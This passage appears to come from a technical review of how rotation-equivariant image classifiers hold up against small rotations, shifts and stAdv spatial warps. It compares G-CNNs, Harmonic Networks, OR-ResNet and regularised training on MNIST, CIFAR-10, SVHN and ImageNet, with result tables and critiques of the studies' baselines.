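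The rotated MNIST benchmark also leaves this open, because it includes each test digit at only one random angle. The symmetry does limit the possibilities if we assume that whenever an exactly C_N-invariant network misclassifies a digit, it does so over a range of angles at least one degree wide. The symmetry repeats that range N times around the circle, so the network misclassifies the digit at N/360 or more of all angles. The share of digits misclassified at some angle is then at most 360/N times the average error. This limit is 90 × 1.02%, or 92%, for the C_4 network and 22.5 × 0.82%, or 18%, for the C_16 network. The worst-case accuracy of the C_4 network could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 99%. For C_16 the lower limit would be 82%, if its invariance were exact.

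## Small rotations, shifts and warps against three equivariant designs

Worst-case accuracy can barely be inferred from mean test error on rotated digits, so it has to be measured by attacking the network directly. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested three equivariant designs against rotations, shifts and smooth warps. They concluded that networks with discrete rotation symmetry were significantly more robust to small rotations and shifts than ordinary networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) extends this claim to rotation-equivariant networks in general. The measurements support a much weaker claim, partly because they are averages and partly because the largest differences come from a baseline that looks faulty.

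### The networks and the grid

The three designs are a G-CNN with p4m symmetry, the Harmonic Network and the Oriented Response Network. The Oriented Response Network, from 2017, uses filters that rotate in discrete steps during the convolution.

Dumont and colleagues did not test any of the equivariant designs on all three datasets. On MNIST, they compared an ordinary network, a Harmonic Network and a G-CNN. Each had seven layers of 5×5 filters and about 34,000 parameters, and they removed architecture-specific features as far as they could. On CIFAR-10, they trained a 44-layer residual network and its G-CNN version, which they call G-ResNet, with 2.6 million parameters each. They could not get a Harmonic Network to competitive accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they trained no networks themselves. They compared OR-ResNet, an 18-layer residual version of the Oriented Response Network supplied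 by that network's designers, with a standard residual network of the same depth.

Two networks with equal parameter counts can compute different numbers of response maps. Dumont and colleagues followed the CIFAR-10 procedure of Cohen and Welling, whose 44-layer p4m network has 11, 23 and 45 filters in its three stages, compared with 32, 64 and 128 in the ordinary network. Each p4m filter produces eight response maps, so the equivariant network computes 88, 184 and 360 maps, nearly three times as many as the ordinary one. If it resists an attack better, the extra maps could be the reason as easily as the symmetry.

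The grid resembles that of Engstrom and colleagues but covers a narrower range of angles. It has 21 rotations, from −10 to 10 degrees in one-degree steps, and shifts of up to 3 pixels in either direction on each axis. Dumont and colleagues do not state the step between shifts. Whole-pixel steps would give 21 × 7 × 7 = 1,029 transformations per image, including the unchanged image, while five values per axis, as in the earlier grid, would give 21 × 5 × 5 = 525.

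The ImageNet attack is much milder than the MNIST and CIFAR-10 attacks. Three pixels is 11% of the width of an MNIST image and 9% of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 1.3% of the 224-pixel images that the ImageNet networks receive. The experimenters also moved the ImageNet images at 256×256 pixels before cropping them, so the edges filled mostly with real image content instead of black.

The range of angles is too narrow for the G-CNN's exact symmetry to guarantee anything. Of the three networks, only the Harmonic Network is designed to be equivariant to every angle the attacker may use.

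### How stAdv bends an image

The smooth warps come from an attack called stAdv. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, designed it to deform a picture so gently that people barely notice. Each pixel i of the new image gets its own pair of numbers, (Δu_i, Δv_i), pointing to the place in the original image from which it takes its brightness. All the pairs together form the flow field f. The program computes that brightness by bilinear interpolation:

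x′_i = Σ_q x_q (1 − |u_i + Δu_i − u_q|) (1 − |v_i + Δv_i − v_q|),

where (u_i, v_i) is the position of pixel i and q runs over the four pixels nearest to the place it points to. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore 1,568 adjustable numbers, so the attacker follows gradients instead of searching a grid.

The attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and looks for the flow that minimises

L_adv(f) + τ L_flow(f).

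The first term measures how far the target label is from winning. If g_j is the network's score for class j, it is

L_adv = max( max_{j≠t} g_j(x′) − g_t(x′), 0 ),

which falls to zero once no other class scores higher than t. The second term is a smoothness penalty,

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ),

where p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. The weight τ sets how much the attacker pays for distortion.

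The penalty depends only on differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a flow that moves every pixel by the same amount has no total variation, so stAdv can shift the whole image without penalty. Rotating the image by θ adds 2 sin(θ/2) for each pair of neighbours, or 0.17 at 10 degrees. Over a 28×28 digit, with up to four neighbours per pixel, this adds up to about 530, which becomes 53 at the τ of 0.10 that Dumont and colleagues used. Rotating the whole digit by 10 degrees therefore lowers the attack's total loss only if it closes a score gap larger than 53. Small local bends add much less to the penalty, and Xiao and colleagues found that their flows were concentrated along the edges of digits and on the main object in photographs.

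With τ = 0.05, stAdv reached its target label in at least 99.9% of attempts on three MNIST networks and in 98.8% and 99.6% on two CIFAR-10 networks. When 93 online participants compared warped photographs with their originals, they picked the warped one as more realistic in 47% of 2,740 judgements, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the difference. Training against pixel noise protected only partly against the warps. On a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, FGSM succeeded 22.8% of the time and stAdv 49.2%.

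The attack has no hard limit on how far a pixel may move, so its success rate depends on τ, the weight on the smoothness penalty. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) later replaced this penalty with a fixed bound on the flow. Dumont and colleagues doubled τ from its value in the original experiments and wrote their own implementation, since none was public, so their stAdv success rates can be compared with each other but not with the original ones. They ran one attack per image towards each wrong label, or nine per image on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

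### Results on three datasets

The table gives each network's error on unchanged test images and then its attack success rate, all in percent. "Both" means rotation combined with shifts.

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Harmonic | MNIST, G-CNN | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, G-ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, OR-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 8.9 | 6.1 | 30.6 | 28.9 |
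| Both | 6.2 | 20.5 | 3.4 | 88.4 | 70.1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Rotation only | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 77.9 | 52.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Shift only | 2.6 | 17.6 | 1.4 | 88.8 | 66.5 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| stAdv | 92.6 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 83.4 | 83.1 | not tested | not tested |

The G-CNNs did better than the ordinary networks in every row. The rate for combined rotations and shifts fell from 6.2% to 3.4% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 networks were nearly equal against stAdv, at 83.4% and 83.1%.

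On ImageNet the differences are small, with OR-ResNet slightly better under rotation and slightly worse under pure shifts. Dumont and colleagues describe its advantage under the combined attack as a 19% drop, but a drop from 6.8% to 5.7% is about 16%. They got 19% by dividing by the smaller number, whereas they divided by the larger one for rotations on CIFAR-10. Separate teams trained the two ImageNet networks, so differences in training could explain a gap of one percentage point.

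Dumont and colleagues also tried two pixel-level attacks, FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool moves an image step by step towards the nearest point where the label changes. Both attacks completely fooled the classifiers in almost all cases, and they concluded that equivariance gave no significant protection against pixel noise. They do not report the success rates or the size of the perturbations. Because DeepFool keeps going until the label changes, the useful measurement for that attack is how much it had to change the image. One network could need twice as much noise as another and still show the same success rate. This result therefore cannot settle later claims that equivariant networks do resist pixel-level attacks.

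### An average over the grid

Dumont and colleagues define the attack success rate as the average fraction of attacks that fool the classifier, leaving out images that it misclassifies from the start. If n_c images remain, then

average success rate = (1 / (n_c·|S|)) Σₓ Σₜ (1 − c(x, t)),

where S and c(x, t) have the same meaning as in the formulas for average-case and worst-case accuracy. This is the chance that a transformation picked at random from the grid works, not the chance that a full search finds an error.

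Adding rotations to a grid of shifts cannot lower an attack's worst-case success rate, because the grid still contains every pure shift. On CIFAR-10, however, the success rate against the ordinary network fell from 88.8% for shifts alone to 88.4% for the combination, which confirms that the reported rates are averages.

A low average attack success rate can be misleading. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network that classified 99.3% of unchanged digits correctly and 94.2% after one random rotation and shift. Its average success rate was therefore 5 to 6%, close to the 6.2% for Dumont and colleagues' ordinary network. Under the full grid of rotations and shifts, its accuracy was 26.0%, a worst-case success rate of 74%. Those rotations went up to 30 degrees, so 74% is not an estimate for Dumont and colleagues' network, but that network's low average does not rule out a similar worst-case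 rate.

An average misclassification rate sets an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, because images that survive every transformation add nothing to it. Taken at face value, G-ResNet's 70.1% means that at most 29.9% of the correctly classified images survive every transformation, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 28%. For the MNIST G-CNN, the limit is 96.6% of the correctly classified digits, and the true share could be anywhere below that.

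The stAdv success rates are also averages, taken over target labels. The MNIST G-CNN's 80.1% means that, on average, about seven of the nine attacks on each digit succeeded. An attacker who accepts any wrong label needs only one of the nine to succeed, so at most a fifth of the digits withstood all nine.

### Discrete and continuous symmetry on MNIST

The Harmonic Network failed most often, although its symmetry seems best suited to small rotations. Rotations fooled it 4.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the ordinary network. Dumont and colleagues note that an earlier paper made similar observations about another rotation-equivariant design. Standard accuracy did not predict the Harmonic Network's weakness, since the two networks' errors on unchanged digits were 0.69% and 0.68%.

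Most of the Harmonic Network's failures came from shifts. Moving the digit by up to 3 pixels without any rotation fooled it 17.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. A Harmonic Network slides its filters across the image just as an ordinary network does, so its convolutions should handle whole-pixel shifts equally well. The cause is probably something else about this particular network, such as its pooling, handling of image borders or training. Dumont and colleagues don't explain why shifts fooled it so often.

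One plot shows how the failures are distributed over digits. For the ordinary network and the G-CNN, the number of digits falls smoothly as the fraction of transformations that fool the network rises. The Harmonic Network has a second peak at around 0.3, so it misclassified a distinct group of digits under almost a third of the grid. If the shifts moved in whole pixels, a digit that was misclassified whenever it moved two or three pixels in one direction would fail under 2/7 of the grid, or 0.29. That would fit the peak, but there is no breakdown by direction to check it against.

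These failures depended little on the angle of rotation, whose correlation with the success rate was 0.28 for the ordinary network, 0.18 for the G-CNN and 0.12 for the Harmonic Network. Dumont and colleagues read the lower values as lower sensitivity to the rotation angle. The Harmonic Network's low value does not show that it is robust, because a network that fails often at every angle due to the shifts also shows a low correlation.

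Yet the same network had the lowest stAdv success rate of the three, 77.7%. The experimenters suggest this could reflect its equivariance to local rotations of any angle, which is possible because stAdv relies on local bends. But stAdv also depends on useful gradients, and its search may have been less effective on a network with complex-valued features. The network's apparent advantage is harder to believe because whole-image shifts fool it unusually often and stAdv does not penalise them, although a shift helps stAdv only if it leads to the chosen label. A longer search or a different optimiser could have shown whether the network was robust or just hard to search.

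The G-CNN's result on MNIST is more believable. The G-CNN cut the attacks' average success rate roughly in half for shifts and for the combined attack, and by a quarter for rotations. The ordinary network's rates are also in the expected range. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, MNIST accuracy fell only from 99.3% to 98.6% under random shifts of the same size.

The quarter-turn guarantee cannot explain the improvement. The network may have learned better filters, or it may benefit from having more response maps than an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. It was also more accurate on unchanged digits. Dumont and colleagues report one value per network and no variation between training runs, which matters when the difference is as small as 0.9% against 1.2%.

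### The CIFAR-10 baseline

Equivariance has by far its largest advantage, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network failed there on 88.8% of shifts of at most 3 pixels, a figure that is hard to reconcile with other measurements.

Engstrom and colleagues tested shifts of the same size on ordinary residual networks. Their standard network was 92.6% accurate on unchanged images and 88.5% accurate after a random shift. Its training included random crops, which make a network more tolerant of shifts, so they also trained a network without crops. That network was 90.3% accurate on unchanged images and 82.0% accurate after a random shift.

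The network without crops is the fairer comparison. Dumont and colleagues' test errors of 8.9% and 6.1% are close to the 9.45% and 6.46% that Cohen and Welling reported for training without augmentation, and further from the 5.61% and 4.94% they reported with flips and small shifts. The match is only suggestive, because *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) could not reproduce Cohen and Welling's figures and obtained 13.10% and 8.06% without augmentation.

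Accuracy after random shifts gives a range for the average success rate, not an exact value, because the network classifies some images correctly only after a shift. The table compares the average success rates in percent.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ResNet, Dumont and colleagues | G-ResNet, Dumont and colleagues | Ordinary network without crops, Engstrom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts up to 3 pixels | 88.8 | 66.5 | 9 to 20 |
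| Rotations | 77.9 (±10°) | 52.1 (±10°) | 23 to 34 (±30°) |
| Both | 88.4 (±10°) | 70.1 (±10°) | 40 to 50 (±30°) |

Dumont and colleagues' ResNet failed at least four times as often under shifts as Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network trained without crops. It also failed more than twice as often under rotations, although its range of angles was only a third as wide. When Engstrom and colleagues chose the most damaging of 25 shifts for each image, they fooled their network on 49% of the images it had classified correctly. A random shift did more damage than that to the ResNet.

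In a second odd result, Dumont and colleagues found that the combined attack on the ResNet had a success rate between 0 and 0.2 on every image in the class "bird". They concluded that only for this class had the network learned features nearly invariant to these transformations.

A simpler explanation is that the network labelled almost every transformed image "bird". Bird images would then stay correct and nearly all others would be misclassified. CIFAR-10 has ten equally large classes, so the average attack success rate would be about 90%, close to the measured 88.4% and 88.8%. If birds make up a tenth of the images and had success rates of at most 20%, the other nine classes must have averaged 96 to 98%. To reach those rates without favouring one label, a classifier would have to misread nearly every photograph of a truck, ship or horse after nearly every small movement, including many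 of only a pixel or two.

Several other results fit this explanation. The distribution of success rates has two clear peaks, as it would if each image were misclassified either almost always or almost never. The correlation with the rotation angle was only 0.07 for the ResNet, as expected if the label hardly depended on the angle, but 0.33 for G-ResNet. Dumont and colleagues found this contrast surprising because it reverses the pattern on MNIST. Random shifts also fooled the ResNet more often than stAdv did, although stAdv can shift the image without penalty. If shifts led only to "bird", they would have helped stAdv with just one of its nine target labels.

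This is an inference, since Dumont and colleagues do not report which wrong labels the network gave. A mismatch in preprocessing is one possible cause. They trained with public code, including Cohen's *G-CNN Experiments*, which preprocesses the CIFAR-10 images on its first run and saves the result. If the attack transformed the original photographs and then skipped or changed the preprocessing, the network would have received brightness values unlike any in its training data and could easily have given every image the same label.

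The lower rate for pure rotations, 77.9%, counts somewhat against the skipped-preprocessing explanation, because skipping preprocessing should spoil a one-degree rotation as badly as a three-pixel shift. The attack may instead have transformed images that were already preprocessed. If the preprocessing treated each position in the frame differently, a shifted image would no longer have the statistics the network was trained on, and a very slight rotation would do less harm. Black borders are a less likely cause, since filling the empty space with the image's edge pixels made no significant difference.

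Any such fault would probably have affected G-ResNet as well. It failed on 66.5% of shifts, at least three times the rate of the ordinary network without crops in the other experiment, and its success rates also had two peaks, though less pronounced. If there was a fault, the 18-point gap under the combined attack may show only that G-ResNet classifies badly prepared images better. Two simple checks would settle this. One is to pass unshifted images through the attack code, which should leave accuracy at 91.1%. The other is to count how often the network predicted "bird".

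## Worst-case grid search against an equivariant ResNet and regularised training

In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) measured worst-case accuracy, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every small rotation and shift. This cannot be read from the averages that Dumont and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues compared equivariant networks with ordinary ones trained to give the same prediction before and after an image moves. The ordinary networks trained this way had the highest worst-case accuracy. But an equivariant ResNet trained on randomly rotated images did clearly better than an ordinary ResNet trained with the same kind of augmentation, and Yang and colleagues did not combine the equivariant architecture with their training method.

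### The attack and the networks

The attack uses the 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues, with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The scores are worst-case accuracies. The five shifts along each axis are 1.5 pixels apart, so many of the transformations require interpolation even without rotation.

To see how many errors this grid misses, Yang and colleagues attacked some of their networks with 7,500 transformations, combining 75 angles with ten shifts per axis. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28% for a network with adversarial training, and from 75.89% to 74.58% for a network using their own method. They did not report this check for the equivariant networks.

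The main equivariant network is the p4m G-ResNet44, the 44-layer design from Cohen and Welling that Dumont and colleagues also attacked. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. Its equivariance is guaranteed for quarter turns but not for the smaller rotations used in the attack.

Yang and colleagues also tested two networks designed to straighten the image before classifying it. They reported results for these only on SVHN, because they could not get either above 86% accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. In a Spatial Transformer Network, a small network predicts a transformation from the image, the program applies it, and a second network classifies the result. The correction is learned, so it is not guaranteed to be right. The Equivariant Transformer Network generalises an earlier design that converts the image to log-polar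 coordinates, where a rotation about the centre becomes a shift, so convolutions can treat rotations as they treat shifts.

Each equivariant network was trained under two augmentation settings. The standard setting used random mirror flips and shifts of up to 4 pixels, and the second added random rotations. The comparison network was an ordinary 32-layer residual network, ResNet-32.

### Penalising a change in the prediction

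The rival method uses regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss that training minimises. Ordinary augmentation trains the network on rotated images and their labels. The rival method also penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the original image and the rotated one.

For each training image x with label y, the program first looks for a damaging transformation. It draws ten random combinations of rotation and shift and keeps the worst, x′. A full grid search at this stage would require 775 evaluations per image at every training step. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) likewise kept grid search for testing finished models and used the worst of a few random draws during training. The program then computes the class scores f(x) and f(x′) and adjusts the weights to reduce the average of

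ℓ(f(x), y) + λ R(x),

where ℓ is the usual classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty R. One version of the penalty is the squared distance between the two sets of scores,

R(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If p_j(x) is the probability that the network assigns to class j, then

R(x) = Σ_j p_j(x′) log( p_j(x′) / p_j(x) ).

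Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the moved one. The KL penalty is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the network gave 0.6 on both images, the penalty would be zero, although more confidence in the correct class would still lower the classification loss. The penalty therefore pushes the two predictions together even when both images are classified correctly.

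Adversarial training fits the same formula. If λ = 1 and R(x) = ℓ(f(x′), y) − ℓ(f(x), y), the loss on the original image cancels and only ℓ(f(x′), y) remains. This is the worst-of-10 training that Engstrom and colleagues used.

Yang and colleagues tried many variants. Some replaced the first term of the formula with the loss on the moved image, ℓ(f(x′), y), or used both losses. Others chose x′ to maximise the classification loss instead of the penalty, or found it with five gradient steps on the angle and shifts. The variant that needed the least computation kept the penalty but drew one random transformation instead of searching.

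In the preprint by Yang and colleagues, gradient search was a poor attack but useful for training. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with gradient search was 89.87% accurate under a gradient attack but only 69.74% accurate under grid search. Yet the preprint's highest worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a network trained with gradient search and a KL penalty. Drawing 20 random transformations instead of ten improved results little and took about three times as long.

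### Accuracy on unchanged and worst-case images

The table gives mean accuracy in percent from the NeurIPS version, whose CIFAR-10 figures differ slightly from the preprint's. "Natural" means accuracy on unchanged test images. Adversarial training and the penalties used the worst of ten random transformations, except where the table mentions gradient search or one random draw. All the penalised networks were trained with a classification loss on transformed images, and the one with gradient search also used that loss on the originals.

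| Network and training | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, natural | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, standard | 92.11 | 9.52 | 95.48 | 18.85 |
| ResNet-32, random rotations | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| ResNet-32, adversarial training | 91.78 | 70.97 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| ResNet-32, KL penalty, one random draw | 89.43 | 73.32 | 96.23 | 90.92 |
| ResNet-32, KL penalty | 90.31 | 76.61 | 96.13 | 92.71 |
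| ResNet-32, squared-distance penalty | 90.53 | 77.06 | 96.53 | 92.55 |
| ResNet-32, KL penalty, gradient search | 89.82 | 78.79 | 96.14 | 92.42 |
| G-ResNet44, standard | 93.39 | 16.85 | 96.07 | 25.12 |
| G-ResNet44, random rotations | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |
| Equivariant Transformer, standard | – | – | 95.53 | 13.15 |
| Equivariant Transformer, random rotations | – | – | 95.57 | 84.21 |
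| Spatial Transformer, standard | – | – | 95.61 | 36.68 |
| Spatial Transformer, random rotations | – | – | 95.55 | 79.28 |

With standard training, G-ResNet44 classified 93.39% of unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 16.85% under all 775 transformations. That is an attack success rate of 82%, compared with 90% for ResNet-32. Attacks on Dumont and colleagues' ordinary network had an average success rate nearly as high as this worst case, over a narrower range of angles. This is further reason to doubt that baseline, although Yang and colleagues trained with random shifts, which should help their network.

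Yang and colleagues claim a relative error reduction of roughly 20% over adversarial training, not over equivariant networks. On CIFAR-10, the squared-distance penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 70.97% to 77.06%, which cut the error by 21% but only by six percentage points. On SVHN, the KL penalty cut the error by 24%, or about two and a half points. In the preprint, worst-case accuracy rose more on CIFAR-100, from 38.21% with adversarial training to 52.58% with the best regularised network.

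They conclude that regularised training matches or outperforms equivariant architectures, and the table supports this for worst-case accuracy. Even with one random draw, the KL penalty gave the ordinary network 73.32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.64% for G-ResNet44 with random rotations. On SVHN the lead was six points. But G-ResNet44 was 3.7 points more accurate than that regularised network on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. G-ResNet44 also matched the worst-case accuracy of adversarial training, with higher natural accuracy and one random transformation per training image instead of ten, although a p4m network requires more computation per image.

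### What the architecture adds and what rotation training adds

The table uses the two training settings to compare the effect of the architecture with that of random rotations. The first two columns of numbers give each equivariant network's worst-case accuracy minus that of ResNet-32 under the same type of augmentation. The last column gives the gain from adding random rotations to the equivariant network's training. All values are in percentage points.

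| Network | Architecture, standard training | Architecture, random rotations | Rotations added to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | +7.3 | +13.4 | +54.8 |
| G-ResNet44, SVHN | +6.3 | +2.3 | +59.8 |
| Equivariant Transformer, SVHN | −5.7 | +1.6 | +71.1 |
| Spatial Transformer, SVHN | +17.8 | −3.3 | +42.6 |

Rotation training accounts for most of the worst-case accuracy in every case. It also raised ResNet-32's accuracy by 49 points on CIFAR-10 and 64 on SVHN. Without it, every equivariant network classified fewer than 40% of the images correctly under the full grid.

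The seven-point advantage of G-ResNet44 after standard training on CIFAR-10 is hard to attribute to its symmetry, because two ordinary networks can differ by as much. Engstrom and colleagues measured a worst-case accuracy of 2.80% on the same grid with their standard residual network, almost seven points below ResNet-32. After training with random rotations and shifts, however, the two teams' ordinary networks scored almost the same, at 58.90% and 58.29%. The 13-point advantage of G-ResNet44 in that setting is therefore much better evidence that the equivariant network is more robust. Its worst-case error was 28.36%, about a third lower than ResNet-32's 41.71%.

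That still does not show that symmetry caused the improvement. G-ResNet44 has 12 more layers than ResNet-32 and the extra response maps of a p4m network. Adding random rotations reduced natural accuracy by 2.2 points for ResNet-32 but by only 0.3 for G-ResNet44. Spare capacity could produce this pattern, because a larger network can learn rotated images without losing accuracy on upright ones. Sharing weights between orientations could also produce it, if filters learned at one angle help recognise objects at others. Testing an ordinary network with as many layers and response maps would help distinguish these explanations.

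The SVHN results give less support to built-in symmetry. After rotation training, the three specialised architectures scored from 3.3 points below ResNet-32 to 2.3 points above it, and all fell well short of adversarial training. With standard training, the Equivariant Transformer did worse than ResNet-32. Translations may be part of the reason, since a rotation becomes a shift in log-polar coordinates only if the centre is in the right place. Yang and colleagues do not report rotations and translations separately, so the cause is uncertain.

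### Why robustness need not cost natural accuracy

Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to rotations and shifts need not reduce accuracy on unchanged images. They divide all images into non-overlapping transformation sets, each containing the versions of one picture that occur in the data, such as the same house number photographed at slightly different tilts. The natural loss N(f) of a classifier f is its average loss on the images as they occur. The robust loss W(f) replaces each image's loss with the highest loss in its set.

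The theorem requires the probabilities of the labels to be the same throughout each transformation set. It also assumes unlimited data and a family of classifiers broad enough to include every invariant function. One prediction is then best for all versions of a picture, so some invariant classifier f* minimises the natural loss. Because f* gives every version the same prediction, its highest loss in a set equals its average loss there, and W(f*) = N(f*). For any other classifier f,

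W(f) ≥ N(f) ≥ N(f*) = W(f*).

So f* minimises both losses. If another classifier g also minimises the robust loss, then N(g) ≤ W(g) = N(f*), so g also minimises the natural loss. The argument does not apply to L-infinity noise in general, because the allowed perturbations of neighbouring images overlap and do not divide images into separate sets.

The SVHN results agree with the theorem. The penalties raised natural accuracy from 95.48% to between 96.1% and 96.5%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the varied tilts of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, where objects mostly stand upright, the penalties in the table lowered natural accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 points. This does not contradict the theorem, which describes the best possible classifier given unlimited data.

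Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show for linear regression, in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, that correctly labelled extra examples can make a model worse when data are limited. Suppose the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. A method that picks the smallest weights consistent with its data estimates both as 0. If we add an example with both inputs equal to 1 and the correct output of 1, the method estimates both weights as 0.5. This improves the first weight but makes the second wrong. The average squared error on the test data rises if the second input has more than three times the variance of the first. The remedy they studied also uses unlabelled images, and on CIFAR-10 it improved both natural and worst-case accuracy for rotations.

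### How cropping and padding strain the assumptions

Assuming that rotation preserves labels is reasonable for small rotations, since a house number keeps its value when it tilts by 30 degrees. The larger difficulty is that rotated digital images do not form neat transformation sets.

Yang and colleagues assume that each digital image corresponds to exactly one continuous picture. Rotation inside a fixed square frame breaks this assumption, because rotating the image back does not restore the corners that left the frame. Two images that differ only near the edges can become identical after cropping, and if they have different labels, no classifier can classify both correctly.

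Cropping probably explains only a small part of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on randomly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 images, with and without black borders added to prevent cropping. Worst-case accuracy was 63.64% with the borders and 58.90% without them. The networks were trained separately, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of cropping.

The black corners create another problem because they do not occur in the original photographs. The theorem's transformation sets contain only images from the data, so the theorem does not cover most images in the attack. A sufficiently flexible classifier could still handle these images without losing natural accuracy, but a real network has to learn how. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained with black fill lost significant accuracy when the attack filled the space by mirroring the image, as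 did networks trained with mirrored fill when the attack used black.

An additional experiment in the preprint suggests how much interpolation and padding can matter. Yang and colleagues trained one ResNet-32 to predict the attack's angle and shifts, and used the ResNet-32 trained on random rotations as the classifier. When they used the predictions to move the attacked CIFAR-10 image back, worst-case accuracy was 44.88%, well below the 58.29% the classifier achieved alone. Accuracy rose to 83.05% when they instead subtracted the predicted values from the attack's angle and shifts and applied only the remainder to the original image.

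A deployed classifier could not use this second version because it receives only the attacked image. But both versions use the same predictions, so the 38-point difference comes from transforming the image twice. The two procedures would give the same picture on a continuous plane without borders, but on a 32-pixel image the second transformation adds more blur and black space.

The attack can also produce images outside the sets covered by the theorem. Yang and colleagues choose a search range wide enough to turn any version of a picture in a set into any other. A range of 30 degrees either way therefore corresponds to sets that span 30 degrees in total, for example from −15 to 15. If a photograph is tilted by 15 degrees, the attacker can turn it to 45, where the theorem does not apply.

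### Combining the architecture with the penalty

The comparison between architecture and regularisation is incomplete because Yang and colleagues used the penalties only on ordinary networks. They trained the ordinary ResNet-32 with standard augmentation, random rotations, adversarial training and a penalty, but the equivariant G-ResNet44 with only the first two. A fair test would train both kinds of network in all four ways. On CIFAR-10, adding the KL penalty to one random draw raised the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy by 15 points. An equal gain would take G-ResNet44 to nearly 87%, but the gain would be smaller if the architecture and the penalty correct many of the same errors.

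The networks would also need to match in depth, parameters and, as far as possible, the number of response maps. These cannot all be equal at once, so the test would need more than one ordinary baseline. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its worst-case accuracy on the test images, which favours the regularised networks. They found that a wide range of values beat unregularised training, so choosing λ this way is unlikely to explain a lead of five points or more. It could, however, affect the 1.7-point lead of the KL penalty with one random draw. Choosing λ separately for each architecture, on separate validation images, would remove the problem.

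Separate results for rotations and shifts would show where rotation symmetry helps. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on random rotations and shifts. Its worst-case accuracy was 76.33% over the 31 angles alone, 79.01% over the 25 shifts alone and 58.90% over all combinations. Much of the damage therefore involves shifts, which rotation symmetry does not address. The test should also include a C_12 steerable network, whose symmetry relates some of the angles on the grid to each other.

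The range of datasets is another limitation. In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called CIFAR-10 and SVHN highly specialised and asked why the experiments did not include larger datasets such as ImageNet. The reviewer also wanted more analysis of why regularisation works.

Yang and colleagues left combining specialised architectures with regularised adversarial training to future work. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) came close to testing this in *Training or Architecture?*, which compared ordinary networks trained with KL and squared-distance penalties to a method that rotates each image to a standard orientation before classification. But their main comparison paired that method only with standard training and random rotations, not with the penalties. No published experiment appears to train a G-CNN or steerable network with such a penalty and then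 measure its worst-case accuracy by grid search.

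## Average and worst-case accuracy over every angle in one-degree steps

Attacks limited to 10 or 30 degrees either way never test the quarter-turn guarantee. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, the published version of their 2021 preprint, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022) rotated every test image through the full circle in one-degree steps, without shifts. They reported each network's average and worst-case accuracy alongside its clean accuracy (on unrotated images). All figures are means over five runs.

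### Pooling over four quarter turns

One of the methods they tested, transformation-invariant pooling or TI-pooling, makes an ordinary network invariant without changing its layers. The program makes rotated copies of the input, runs the same network on each copy and pools the resulting features before the final classification. Gandikota and colleagues used four copies, rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. If h computes the features and c turns the pooled features into class scores, then

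f(x) = c( pool( h(x), h(R₉₀x), h(R₁₈₀x), h(R₂₇₀x) ) ).

When an attacker rotates the image by a quarter turn, TI-pooling produces the same four copies in a different order, which doesn't affect the pooled result. Each copy goes through the whole network separately, so a downsampling layer that doesn't fit the image can't break the invariance, as it can in a p4 network. TI-pooling is therefore a clean test of exact C_4 invariance. It has no more weights than the ordinary network but needs four times the computation. Its individual layers are not equivariant, so a G-CNN might learn different filters and behave differently at angles between the quarter turns.

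### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracies in percent for an 18-layer residual network trained from scratch and tested on images rotated with bilinear interpolation. The last column is the attack success rate, calculated from the clean and worst-case figures.

| Network and training | Clean | Average | Worst case | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 | 98.6 |
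| Random rotations | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 | 47.7 |
| TI-pooling | 93.56 | 66.46 | 20.22 | 78.4 |
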